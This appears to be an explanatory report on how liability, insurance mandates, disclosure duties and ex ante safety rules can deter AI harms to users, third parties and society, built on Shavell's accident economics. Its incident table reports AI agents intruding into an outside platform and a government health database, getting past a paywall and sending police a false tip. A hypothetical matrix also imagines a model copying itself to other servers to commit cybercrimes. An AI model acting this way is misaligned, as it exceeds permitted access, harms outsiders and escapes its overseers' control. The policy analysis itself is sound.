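# AI harms to users, third parties and everyone: choosing between liability, insurance, disclosure and rules set in advance

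## The four instruments and why it matters who is harmed

AI systems can harm the people who use them, outsiders who never dealt with them and, in the worst case, whole societies. Governments and courts have four main instruments for reducing such harm. Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards. An insurance mandate requires anyone who carries on an activity to hold liability cover. A disclosure duty requires people or firms to tell users, the public or a regulator about risks. An ex ante rule is a requirement that applies before any harm occurs, such as a safety standard, a test or a licence. How well each instrument suits a particular harm depends largely on who bears it.

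User harm falls on someone who buys or uses an AI system, so the price, terms or warnings can in principle reflect the risk. For example, an accounting program might miscalculate a subscriber's tax bill. Third-party harm falls on someone who has no dealings over the system with its developer (the firm that builds the model) or its deployer (the firm or person that puts it to work). For example, a delivery robot might knock down a pedestrian, or somebody else's AI agent might delete a company's records. Catastrophic harm is so large or widespread that no defendant or insurer could pay for it in full, such as an epidemic that someone started with an AI system's help.

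### The cost of accidents and the cost of care

Economists call third-party harm an externality because it falls on people other than those who decide to carry on the activity. The economist Steven Shavell gives the classic example in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). A factory's smoke does $1,000 of damage, and a $100 scrubber would prevent it. If the factory owes its neighbour nothing, its owner has no financial reason to buy the scrubber. The neighbour could offer to pay for it, and both would gain from any payment between $100 and $1,000. But such bargains are practical only when there are few parties and they can find each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* points out that no driver can negotiate in advance with everyone on the road. A firm that releases an AI model likewise can't negotiate with everyone its customers might injure.

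In the economics of accidents, the usual goal is to minimise the cost of care plus the harm still expected after taking that care. This does not mean preventing every accident, because precautions have costs too. A speed limit of 5 miles per hour would save many lives, but it would also spoil food in transit and slow down ambulances. The total to minimise is x + p(x)h, where x is the spending on making each use of something safer, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, which falls as x rises, and h is the harm if the accident happens.

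Shavell (2002) illustrates the sum in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* with a loss of 100 and three levels of care. The figures would fit, for instance, a firm whose AI agent might wipe an outsider's records on any job.

| Level of care | Probability of accident, p(x) | Expected harm, p(x)h | Cost of care, x | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Moderate | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
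| High | 8% | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Moderate care is best because going from none to moderate costs 3 and prevents 5 of expected harm, while going from moderate to high costs another 3 and prevents only 2. With moderate care, one job in ten still ends in an accident.

The sum counts a loss of 100 the same whether it falls on a rich company or a poor bystander. Shavell usually leaves the distribution of losses out of the analysis, reasoning that taxes and transfers can correct it. So who is harmed matters here only because some victims have influence over the person who creates the risk and others have none.

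### Negligence, strict liability and how much of the activity takes place

If the firm in the example never has to pay for accidents, it takes no care, and the total cost is 15 instead of 13. Either of two liability rules can correct this. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for all the harm it causes. The firm's expected costs then equal society's, which are 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care, so it chooses moderate care. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if its care fell short of a legal standard. If the court sets the standard at moderate care, the firm's expected costs are 15 with no care, 3 with moderate care and 6 with high care, so it again chooses moderate care.

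Judges sometimes reason in nearly these terms. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 American case, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the loss times its size. Shavell doubts that most courts make this calculation, but thinks they reach roughly the same result by weighing risk against the burden of reducing it, mostly by a sense of what is fair.

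Under strict liability, a court needs only to measure the harm, but under negligence it must also establish how much care the injurer took and how much was worth taking. In an AI case, that could mean deciding how many tests a developer should have run before release. Negligence also gives a firm no legal reason to improve any kind of care that the court cannot observe and so leaves out of the standard. Shavell's example is drivers' glances in the mirror. A shorter dictionary entry, also called *Liability for Accidents* (2008), adds an example closer to AI, research and development, which could make an activity safer but which courts would struggle to include in a standard of care.

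The rules also differ in how they affect the activity level, which is how much of the activity takes place. Suppose that running the agent on one job is worth 40 to the firm, and that two jobs are worth 60 in total and three are worth 69. Each job, done with moderate care, costs 3 in care and 10 in expected harm. The third job adds 9 in benefit and 13 in cost, so the firm ought to stop at two. A strictly liable firm stops at two because it pays all 13. Under negligence, the firm meets the standard by taking moderate care and pays only the 3, so it goes ahead with the third job. Courts could in theory rule that a firm had done too much of an activity, but they would have to weigh its customers' benefits against its costs, which Shavell compares to setting production in a centrally planned economy.

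This matters more when more harm remains after reasonable care, so it matters a great deal for blasting and hardly at all for mowing lawns. Legal systems mostly use negligence and keep strict liability for a short list of dangerous things, such as explosives and wild animals, though Shavell finds that the list matches the actual danger only roughly.

### Injurers who do not face the whole bill

The arithmetic so far assumes that the injurer can pay 100. Someone with too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause is judgment-proof, and has too little reason to prevent it. If the firm has assets of only 50, under strict liability it expects to lose 7.5 if it takes no care (15% of 50) and 8 if it takes moderate care (3 for the care plus 10% of 50). It therefore takes no care, although society would still gain from moderate care. Under negligence, the firm would still take moderate care,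 because spending 3 lets it escape liability. With assets below 20, it would take no care under negligence either.

Insurance raises a different problem, moral hazard, which means that a firm tends to take less care when an insurer will bear the loss. If the insurer can see how careful the firm is, it can set the premium at 15, 10 or 8 accordingly, and the firm's choice is the same as before. If the insurer cannot see this and charges everyone the same premium, a fully insured firm saves 3 by taking no care. Insurers and customers then usually agree on partial cover, so that the customer still has something to lose. Fear of moral hazard led many countries to delay the sale of liability insurance for decades, and the Soviet Union did not allow it at all.

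According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on the companies that build the most advanced AI models, moral hazard is typically worse in liability insurance than in insurance against one's own losses. People with generous health cover still want to avoid breaking a leg because they would suffer the injury themselves, but a firm with generous liability cover has no comparable reason to prevent injuries to others.

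### How the four instruments differ

Liability, insurance mandates, disclosure and rules set in advance can all push the firm in the example towards moderate care, but they rely on different people to have the relevant information and price the risk.

| Instrument | When it acts | Who must hold the information | Who sets the price of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | After harm, though the prospect of paying has its effect earlier | The victim, to bring a claim; the court, on harm and (under negligence) on care | The court, through damages |
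| Insurance mandate | Before harm, as a condition of operating; the insurer pays afterwards | The insurer, on how careful the firm is | The insurer, through premiums and terms |
| Disclosure duty | Before harm | The firm, and then whoever reads what it discloses | Buyers, through what they will pay |
| Ex ante rule | Before harm | The regulator, on the risk and on the cost and effect of precautions | No one directly: the regulator fixes the precaution itself |

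A regulator writing a safety standard must decide which precautions are worth their cost, as a court applying negligence does, but without an actual accident to examine. Strict liability spares the state that work, though it depends on victims knowing that someone has harmed them and who did. People exposed to an odourless carcinogen may know neither, and then a public authority may be better placed to act. A person whom an AI system wrongly screened out of a job might be just as unaware.

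The insurance mandate depends on liability. An insurer covers what its customer might owe, so a duty to insure has little effect where the law would not make the firm pay. Liability also depends on insurance, because in practice insurers pay most claims, and the terms of the policy shape how the threat of a lawsuit affects a firm's behaviour. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes from this that if insurers turn out to be good at reducing some kind of AI harm, that is a reason to make developers liable for more of it.

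The argument for a legal duty to disclose is that too little safety information is published voluntarily. A firm gains little by advertising the dangers of its own product. Independent testers could publish them instead, but a magazine that publishes safety ratings earns less than the ratings are worth because readers share them for free.

### Buyers, outsiders and catastrophes

Buyers who see a risk in a product pay less for it or buy from a competitor. If a firm's customers could judge the risks of its AI system perfectly, the firm would have reason to make the system as safe as they were willing to pay for, even without liability. How well the market protects users therefore depends on how well they understand the risks. Shavell guesses that people judge the risks of hammers and bicycles fairly well and those of drugs and complicated machines badly, and AI systems surely belong in the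 second group.

An outsider cannot influence an operator the way a customer can. A pedestrian cannot stop using a delivery robot service they never used. Better information does little for them either, except perhaps to help them avoid the robot. The customer who hires the robot may even prefer a cheaper, more dangerous service. A court, an insurer or a regulator therefore has to put a price on the risk or limit it directly, because the market will not.

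After a catastrophe, there may be nobody able to pay for the harm. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion risks causing $1 trillion in harm, and a $5 million precaution would lower the probability by one in ten thousand. The precaution would prevent $100 million of expected harm, twenty times its cost. But the developer can lose at most $1 billion, so the precaution is worth only about $100,000 to it, and a developer who cares only about money will not take it. Changing from negligence to strict liability would not help, because the developer's assets would still be too small to cover the harm.

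### Where the theory comes from

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that the law should use sanctions only where they deter. By Shavell's account, the economic study of law was then largely dormant until the 1960s. Ronald Coase wrote in 1960 about neighbours who harm each other and how they might bargain over the harm. From 1961, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi published the first analytical studies of how liability rules change behaviour, and he favoured versions of strict liability. Richard Posner, who brought the approach to a wide audience of lawyers in the early 1970s, defended negligence, arguing that an injurer should not pay where prevention would have cost more than the accident. Neither Calabresi nor Posner proved that the rules lead to the lowest total cost. *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (Brown, 1973) gave the first formal proofs. Shavell added the distinction between care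 and activity level in 1980, and his *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compared liability with regulation.

Many philosophers of law reject the economic account of accident law. Ernest Weinrib and Jules Coleman object that it gives one reason why the defendant should pay (to deter) and another why the plaintiff should receive (to encourage lawsuits), but never explains why this defendant owes this plaintiff. On their view, a lawsuit puts right a wrong that one person did to another. If so, replacing lawsuits with licences and insurance funds could lower the cost of accidents but lose something that matters, because wrongdoers would no longer put things right with the people they harmed.

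Economists can reply that lawsuits compensate victims inefficiently, since by several estimates each dollar victims receive costs a dollar or more in legal and administrative expenses. Ordinary insurance would compensate them more cheaply, so the economic case for liability has to rest largely on the accidents it prevents. This reply does not answer Weinrib and Coleman's point about wrongs, but it matters for AI policy because supporters of liability often promise both compensation and safety.

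No settled account yet extends this theory to AI harms, so matching instruments to those harms by class of victim means combining several literatures that do not always start from the same question. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, lists separate lines of research on negligence standards, on product liability, on treating an AI system somewhat like an employee, and on incentives along the chain from developer to deployer. Lawyers also disagree about the basic liability rule. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes to assign fault by examining how a person and an AI agent interacted, and leaves other cases to strict liability, insurance or regulation. It discusses David Vladeck's 2014 argument that strict liability may be the only stable rule for advanced systems. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) also treats strict liability as viable for AI, but acknowledges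 that courts have mostly favored negligence in a dispute between the two rules that goes back to Roman law.

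## Deciding who bears a harm

A subscriber who loses money and a pedestrian whom a robot knocks down are easy to tell apart. Many AI harms are harder to place. A hospital may buy a program, a doctor may use it and a patient may suffer from its mistake. Four questions sort most cases:

1. Did the victim deal with the developer or deployer over the system?
2. Could the victim perceive the risk?
3. Could an identifiable victim sue?
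4. Could any defendant or insurer pay?

The first two questions help determine whether price, terms and warnings can protect the victim, and the last two help determine whether liability and insurance can.

### Dealings over the system, and what the victim could see

Whether people have dealings with an AI developer matters because it helps show whether they get something in return for the risk. According to an essay published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), developers and their customers get most of the benefits of more capable AI, while most of the risk falls on people who have no choice about it.

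The dealings have to concern the system that did the harm. If a firm's delivery robot runs over someone who happens to subscribe to the same firm's chatbot, that person is an outsider to the robot. Legal definitions can also mislead here. Someone who sets an AI agent to trade from home is using it as a firm would, and can harm outsiders in the same way, but the EU's AI Act does not count a person who uses an AI system privately as a "deployer". *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) follows that definition in coding 9,001 AI incidents recorded in public databases since 2016.

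Knowing about a risk mainly helps users, though it may tell an outsider whom to blame afterwards. But even users may not notice a risk that builds up slowly. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that heavy use of a chatbot is hard to distinguish from addiction, and that the companies under suspicion often hold the only data that could settle the question, such as time spent on the device. The harm still falls on a user, but the market gives that user little protection, so the choice of instrument has to begin with much the same assumptions as it would for an outsider.

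### Who could sue, and who could pay

A lawsuit is practical only if someone has suffered a loss of their own, the law treats that loss as grounds for a claim, and the claim is worth bringing. Someone who loses $200 is unlikely to hire a lawyer, but thousands of such people may sue together. In a similar case, people used Illinois's biometric privacy law and other states' laws to sue Clearview AI, which had built a facial recognition database from billions of images on sites such as Facebook. The case ended in a $50 million settlement.

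Allmendinger and colleagues give some evidence that companies pay more attention to harms that somebody can make them pay for. They studied 1,901 incidents involving companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which must tell investors about financially important risks. They checked whether each company's filings mentioned that type of risk before or after the incident. Companies mentioned it neither before nor after 41% of the incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society as a whole. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that harms to the public rarely give any individual a claim, so they seldom become a financial risk for the company. The pattern fits that explanation but does not prove it, because they could observe only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost.

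An organisation can sometimes go to court over a harm to everyone. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profit organisations ask a California court for an order restraining Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, rather than for damages. If they won, the order would work more like a rule set in advance than like liability.

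Whether anyone could pay depends on the size of the loss and the wealth of everyone who might owe it. A two-person company that deploys an AI agent may be judgment-proof against a $5 million loss, but an insurer could easily cover it, so the harm is not catastrophic. Anthropic warned in its filing to sell shares that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The filing also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Companies list worst cases in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors, so the warning is not an estimate of how large the losses would be.

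Insurers may be reluctant to cover a harm that a company could pay for itself. The economics publication EconoFact reports that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as its possible litigation might require, and that insurers hesitate partly because they lack reliable data on AI incidents. Yet Anthropic was able to meet a very large claim from authors. It agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books and is reportedly paying part of it from its own funds.

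### Relationship and size

User harm and third-party harm are defined by the victim's relationship to the developer or deployer, while catastrophic harm is defined by its size. A catastrophe can therefore fall on customers, outsiders or both.

Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sorts accidents in a matrix that distinguishes a "product accident", which harms a customer, from a "non-product accident", which harms a third party.

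| | Product accident | Non-product accident |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A consumer follows an AI model's faulty advice and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces an outsider's copyrighted material |
| Over $100 million, rare and sudden | A firm uses another firm's AI coding agent, which introduces a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down |

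Trout leaves out accidents that are both small and rare because they matter least. He also leaves out frequent disasters, reasoning that investment in AI and use of it would probably fall sharply if it caused them and engineers could not quickly find a remedy. The matrix also excludes deliberate attacks, since attackers cannot insure themselves against the harm they intend.

His threshold of $100 million is much lower than an amount nobody could pay, as Anthropic's settlement shows. California's and New York's laws on the most capable models set their own thresholds. A low threshold is useful for studying insurance, because a $100 million loss can bankrupt a smaller firm. Choosing between liability and rules set in advance requires knowing whether the particular defendants and their insurers could pay.

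The shutdown in the matrix shows how harm to a customer can spread to others. Suppose the platform's owner loses $20 million, and 3 million people who rely on the platform lose $200 each, or $600 million together. Trout's matrix calls this a product accident, though Trout grants that the division is a simplification. About 97% of the loss falls on people who never chose the coding agent, so the owner has reason to press the agent's developer to prevent only its own $20 million loss. If contracts or courts make the owner compensate everyone who relies on the platform, it will care about the full $620 million, and its bargaining with the developer can protect them too.

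Suppose the developer has $2 billion in assets and $500 million in insurance, and that nobody else is liable. It can pay the $620 million loss in full. If the same bug brings down ten such platforms in one week, the loss is $6.2 billion, and the developer can pay only about 40% of it. Each victim's relationship to the developer is the same as before, but the harm is now catastrophic. It makes sense to sort victims by their relationship to the developer, add up all the losses that could come from one cause, and only then ask whether anyone could pay the total.

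### Hard cases

A child who talks to a chatbot is a user, but may not have paid for it or read the terms, and probably can't judge the risk. Protecting children therefore requires instruments that don't depend on their judgement. Families have sued chatbot companies over teenagers' suicides. In these cases, the same death involves user harm to the teenager and third-party harm to parents who never used the chatbot. A warning shown only to the teenager gives the parents no chance to act on it.

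An employee also counts as a user when the employer chose the tool. Employees who understand the danger can ask for higher pay or leave, which gives them some influence over it. A job applicant whom the same employer rejects with an AI screening tool has less influence. The applicant deals with the employer about a job, not the tool, and may never learn that software made the choice, so this is third-party harm.

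Harm to a patient can resemble harm to a user or harm to a third party. If a doctor explains that she wants to use an AI system and the patient could refuse, the patient has a say in its use and the harm is close to user harm. If the doctor says nothing, the patient is like the job applicant. Some patients never have that conversation. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, cite an algorithm for allocating health care that gave white patients more resources than Black patients with the same level of need. No individual patient could have detected this disparity from their own care.

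When a user attacks somebody else, the victim is a third party to the AI system even if they dealt with the attacker. A person who sends money to a scammer agreed to a purchase or an investment, but not to the use of a fake video. Whether the victim counts as a user or a third party can also depend on the defendant. Allmendinger and colleagues mention scam advertisements on Facebook that use deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images or recordings of people. Someone who falls for one is a user of Facebook, so the harm looks like user harm in a claim against its owner, Meta. It is third-party harm in a claim against the firm whose software made the video. American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post, so the claim against Meta may still fail at the third question.

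### Harms spread over many people

Some harms affect many people without causing any single, sudden loss that would bankrupt an insurer. The four questions work poorly for these harms, for reasons that vary from one to another.

An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator is an identifiable outsider with a clear loss that somebody could afford to compensate. But the law does not normally let people sue a competitor for being cheaper. One economic reason is that buyers who pay less for pictures gain some or all of what the illustrator loses, so the loss to society may be much smaller than the illustrator's, and preventing it may not be worth the cost. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that the worst case for jobs may also be the best case for growth, since a system that can replace more workers can also produce more. A legislature can still give victims a right covering part of the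 loss, as Tennessee did for performers when its ELVIS Act extended their publicity rights to AI-generated voices. For the rest of the loss, taxes and unemployment benefits fit better than liability, insurance, disclosure or safety rules.

Disinformation sometimes has an identifiable victim. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove sexual deepfakes after notification, which works because the person in the image can complain. A fabricated campaign video misleads an electorate, and no voter can point to a loss that is theirs alone. The state cannot easily act for voters either. Federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because their breadth threatened parody and satire. Fraud harms both individuals and the public. A scammer's target loses money and could in principle sue, but Arbel and colleagues are more concerned about what happens when everyone,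 including people who have never been defrauded, has to doubt the voice on the telephone.

Concentration of power is similar. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish media outlets by 60 to 80%. The outlets know how much revenue they lost, but their readers also lost some of their free press, a harm to the public that is much harder to claim for. Allmendinger and colleagues found no matching type of risk in companies' filings for 38 of 40 incidents of this kind.

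Being widespread does not by itself make any of these harms catastrophic. A larger insurance fund or a richer defendant would not help if nobody has a claim to bring. Allmendinger and colleagues prefer fines imposed by public authorities, which give a company a financial reason to take care without any victim having to sue. They suggest that competition authorities handle concentration of power. A company can be fined only for breaking a rule, so for these harms the choice is mostly about which rules to set in advance and whether anyone can define the harm clearly enough to enforce them.

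### Other ways of sorting AI harms

Curl and Rozenshtein sort by the kind of harm instead. They wrote for lawmakers, who introduced more than 1,200 state bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Their six categories, which they say overlap, are disinformation, bias in automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm. A shop that uses AI to charge customers different prices may invade their privacy to set the prices, overcharge them and discriminate by race. Sorting by victim groups these three harms together because they all fall on the shopper. The shopper deals with the deployer but probably doesn't know how it sets prices, and so is in a similar position to a patient whose doctor says nothing.

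One kind of harm can need several instruments. Curl and Rozenshtein's security category includes attackers who steal a user's chatbot history, AI-written phishing emails sent to strangers, and help with biological weapons. The first harms users, the second harms third parties and the third could be catastrophic, so a law against "AI security threats" would have to treat them differently. Curl and Rozenshtein's scheme also covers only harms from using AI, so it leaves out the writers whose books were pirated, though they are plainly third parties. Sorting by kind is still better for drafting a prohibition, because a legislature has to say what conduct it is forbidding. To choose how to enforce the prohibition, the legislature needs to know who the victims are.

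Arbel and colleagues argue that lawmakers should regulate AI technology itself, from research and development onwards, rather than one application at a time. They reason that many of the risks come with the technology wherever people use it, that a separate law for each risk would be slow and leave gaps, that people will use general-purpose systems in ways their developers never intended, and that new harms will keep appearing. Bias is their clearest example. A hiring algorithm trained on past decisions may reject a woman because firms seldom hired women before, and her rejection then becomes part of the data used to train later systems. Even if she sues and wins, her lawsuit addresses only one part of that cycle.

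This is a strong argument against expecting lawsuits to catch every harm. It is a weaker argument against sorting harms by victim, because one general-purpose model can harm users, harm third parties and cause a catastrophe, and a regulator that licenses the model still has to decide which of those harms the licence should prevent and which to leave to courts or customers. The disagreement depends on how many harms a regulator could foresee before release. If it could foresee few, even a broad licence would miss most of them, and liability after the event would matter more.

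Studies that count victims don't sort them by their relationship to the firm either. Allmendinger and colleagues record whether an incident harmed an individual, a group, an organisation, society or nature. A chatbot's user and a pedestrian both count as individuals, though only the user can cancel a subscription. They also found victims harder to classify than risks. Two AI models that coded a sample of the incidents scored 0.88 to 0.90 for agreement on the type of risk, where 1 is perfect, but 0.76 to 0.83 on who suffered the harm. *AI Harmonics* (2025) counts incidents by groups such as users, artists, the general public and "vulnerable groups". Vulnerable groups suffered 22 of its physical harms and users 14, but a vulnerable person may be a user or an outsider, so these counts cannot show how much harm falls on people who had no dealings with the firm.

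### Eight incidents

The table sorts eight incidents and lawsuits from 2025 and 2026. The complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs includes the five from 2026 and cites news reports for the last four.

| Incident | Who bore the harm | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides and self-harm (2025) | The teenagers and their families | User harm to the teenagers; third-party harm to their families |
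| Clearview AI's $50 million settlement over scraped images (2025) | People in the images | Third-party harm, small for each person |
| Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books (2025) | Authors and publishers | Third-party harm, large but payable |
| OpenAI's agents break into an outside online platform (July 2026) | The platform's owner | Third-party harm |
| An OpenAI agent gets into an Australian government health database (2026) | The government, and perhaps people whose records it holds | Third-party harm that patients might never notice |
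| An Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder (2026) | The police, and anyone the tip wrongly implicated | Third-party harm, with little money at stake |
| Claude gets past a paywall to Georgia's vote count data (2026) | Whoever charges for the data | Third-party harm, probably small |
| An OpenAI agent tries to break into the University of New Mexico's digital library (2026) | Possibly nobody | Attempted third-party harm |

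Most of the harms in the table fell on third parties, partly because the complaint is about AI systems acting outside human control, which tends to hurt strangers. Ordinary users who take bad advice also rarely make the news. None of the eight harms was catastrophic, and the largest was a copyright dispute that one company could afford to settle. The attempt on the library may have cost the university nothing, which would leave it no damages to claim, but an agent that tries the same thing against a hospital could do serious harm.

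## Testing whether liability alone will produce enough care

A delivery company whose robot breaks a pedestrian's leg will probably face a claim and be able to pay it. An employer whose screening software wrongly rejects a job applicant will probably never hear about the error. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the delivery company a strong reason to take care and the employer hardly any. Shavell's work offers a way to measure this difference in incentives.

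In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell identified four considerations that determine whether liability or rules set in advance will control a risk better:

1. Does the firm or a public authority know more about the risk?
2. Could the firm pay in full for the harm it might cause?
3. Would anyone sue the firm for that harm?
4. How much does each system cost to run?

Liability leaves the firm to decide how much care to take, so it has an advantage where the firm knows more about the risk than an authority would. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, doubts that any authority would know how likely a particular tree in someone's back yard is to fall on the neighbour's garage. But an authority can easily learn how to pasteurise milk, and it may know better than most firms which chemicals cause cancer.

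A firm has about half as much at stake as it should if it could pay for only half the harm it might do, or if only half its victims would sue. Victims may not sue because they can't trace an illness to its source, because it appears decades later, or because a lawsuit costs more than they lost. Suppose an AI agent is certain to cost an outsider $200 unless its operator spends $2 on a check, and suing costs $500. The outsider won't sue, so the operator has no financial reason to buy the check. Shavell points out that if victims were ready to sue in such cases, the firm would take the precaution, so no harm would occur and nobody would need to go to court.

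That also explains why liability can be cheap to run. Courts get involved only after somebody has been harmed, while inspectors also have to check firms that would never have hurt anyone. But each lawsuit is expensive, so this advantage shrinks when accidents are common.

Shavell thinks existing law roughly follows these considerations. It leaves falling trees and collisions at bus stops to lawsuits, and it regulates dams, hotels, drugs and nuclear power, where losses can exceed the owner's wealth or where victims may never learn the cause. He attributes the imperfect fit partly to interest groups' influence on legislation. The four considerations are therefore safer as a guide to what legislatures should do about AI than as an explanation of what they usually do.

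### What a firm expects to pay

Shavell's model turns the questions about paying and suing into a formula. Let h be the harm from an accident, y the firm's assets and q the chance that a victim sues. Under strict liability, a firm that spends x on care wants to minimise

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Society wants to minimise x + p(x)h. The firm therefore acts as though the harm were only q · min(h, y), which is the amount it expects to pay if an accident happens, or its stake. For example, a firm with $80,000 of assets and a 90% chance of facing a lawsuit has a stake of $72,000 in an accident that does $100,000 of harm. It takes the care that would be right for a $72,000 accident.

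Shavell compares this firm's choice with that of a regulator who knows the range of harms that firms might do but not how much harm each firm might do. The regulator has to set one standard, and the best one is the care that suits a firm posing the average harm. Assets and lawsuits no longer matter, because a firm must meet the standard before it can operate. But firms that pose less than the average harm have to spend too much on care, and those that pose more can spend too little.

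In his numerical example, equal numbers of firms could do $10,000 of harm, $11,000 and so on up to $100,000. If a firm spends x dollars on care, the probability of an accident is e^(-0.1x), so each extra $10 removes about 63% of the remaining probability. A firm that could do h dollars of harm should spend more until the last dollar prevents only a dollar of expected harm. This happens when 0.1 · e^(-0.1x) · h = 1, so the best accident probability is 10/h. A firm that could do $10,000 of harm should spend $69.08 and accept one chance in 1,000 of an accident, while one that could do $100,000 should spend $92.10 and accept one chance in 10,000. The best single standard for all firms is $86.12, based on the average harm of $55,000.

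If every firm took exactly the right care, the total cost of care and expected harm would average $94.62 per firm. The table shows the average cost for three combinations of assets and chance of being sued.

| Assets and chance of suit | Liability alone | Standard of $86.12 alone | Both, with the best standard for joint use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $94.73 | $96.13 | $94.73 (standard of $70) |
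| $70,000 and 65% | $96.17 | $96.13 | $96.04 (standard of $76) |
| $60,000 and 50% | $99.44 | $96.13 | $96.13 (standard of $86.12) |

Shavell reports that liability does better than the standard with $80,000 and 90% and with $70,000 and 65%, and that the standard does better with $60,000 and 50%. The averages support this for the strongest and weakest incentives, but with $70,000 and 65% the standard is only 5 cents cheaper.

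### How far the risk exceeds the right level

Under liability, a firm stops adding care when the probability of an accident falls to 10/(q · min(h, y)). The best probability is 10/h, so the accident is h/(q · min(h, y)) times as likely as it should be. When the harm is at least as large as the firm's assets, this ratio is h/(q · y).

Suppose a hypothetical developer has $100 billion of assets and a model that could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, and that victims would certainly sue. If each further $10 million of safety work removed 63% of the remaining probability, the right level of risk would be 1 in 100,000, but the developer would stop at 1 in 10,000, which is ten times as high. It would save $23 million on safety work but raise expected harm from $10 million to $100 million.

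Much smaller harms can produce the same ratio. Suppose a rich company's AI agent might do $10,000 of damage to an outsider's records, and only one victim in ten would ever find out who did it. The company could easily pay, but because it would rarely be sued, the damage is again ten times as likely as it should be. A court could correct this by awarding ten times the harm. Where injurers sometimes escape liability, Shavell recommends damages equal to the harm divided by the probability of being held liable (h/q). Larger awards would not reduce the risk of the $1 trillion catastrophe, because the developer would already lose everything it had. A delivery robot company with $2 million of assets and an 80% chance of being sued over a $200,000 injury would leave the risk only 1.25 times as high as it should be.

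The ratio depends on how quickly care reduces risk. If doubling the spending on safety only halved the probability of an accident, the developer's risk would be about 3.2 times too high (the square root of ten). If the only useful precaution were a single expensive step, the developer might not take it. So the ratio is better for ranking risks than for predicting them.

The assets in the formula should cover everything the owners could lose, including the value of the business. The formula also ignores the customers a firm would lose after an accident, so it overstates the danger to users who can see what went wrong and is more accurate for third parties.

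Under negligence, a firm with a large enough stake still takes full care, like the firm with assets of 50 in the earlier AI agent example. With the exponential formula, a stake of at least 37% of the harm is enough. The developer with $100 billion would take full care against accidents causing up to about $270 billion in harm, but not against one causing $1 trillion. This result requires the court to know how much care was right for that firm, information of a kind that the regulator in the model lacks.

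### Using liability and a standard together

Shavell's main conclusion is that using both liability and a safety standard is often best. Liability gives many firms reason to do more than the standard requires. The regulator can then lower the standard, so that the safest firms don't have to overspend. If firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard falls from $86.12 to $70, and it affects only firms that might do less than about $13,000 of harm. Liability is weaker if firms have $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of being sued. The best standard is then $76, and it affects firms that might do less than about $31,000 of harm.

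If firms can pay at most $60,000 and the chance of being sued is 50%, no firm would spend more than about $80 on care under liability alone. The best standard stays at $86.12, so adding liability to it does not make any firm more careful. If victims always sue and every firm can pay in full, liability alone leads each firm to take the right care, and the standard adds nothing.

A regulator can test whether to combine liability with a standard by comparing the most any firm can expect to pay in damages with the average harm, on which it would base a standard used alone. If the expected payment is larger, some firms will do more than the standard requires, and using both will cost less than using either alone. Suppose the average harm is $55,000. If firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the most they can expect to pay is $72,000, so using both helps. With $70,000 and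 a 65% chance, it is $45,500, and using both still helps a little even though this is below the average harm. With $60,000 and a 50% chance, it is $30,000, and using both does not help.

The hypothetical developer has $100 billion to lose. If a regulator required the care that suits a $1 trillion catastrophe, liability would not make the developer do any more. But if the regulator underestimated the danger and required only the care that suits a $50 billion accident, the developer would exceed the standard to avoid losing $100 billion. So liability can be worth keeping to guard against a regulator's mistakes, even where it would add nothing to a perfect standard.

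Shavell's model leaves out administrative costs, which could easily outweigh the gains in his example. With $70,000 and 65%, joint use saves about 13 cents per firm compared with liability alone, and with $80,000 and 90% it saves about a tenth of a cent. In a footnote, he puts the average probability of an accident under liability at about 0.0003 and the cost of handling each claim at about $200. Liability then costs about 6 cents per firm to run (the footnote prints 18 cents). Inspecting a firm would almost certainly cost more, although a regulator might save money by inspecting only a sample. For the developer that could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, however, bringing its safety work up to the right level would save $67 million overall, enough to pay for many inspectors.

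### When only the regulator knows part of the risk

So far, each firm has known exactly how much harm it might do. In an extension of the model, Shavell divides the harm into two parts. Only the firm knows the first part, which can be anything from $0 to $90,000. Only the regulator knows the second, which is the same for every firm and may be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. Firms know only that these three amounts are equally likely. Each firm has $80,000 of assets and a 90% chance of facing a lawsuit.

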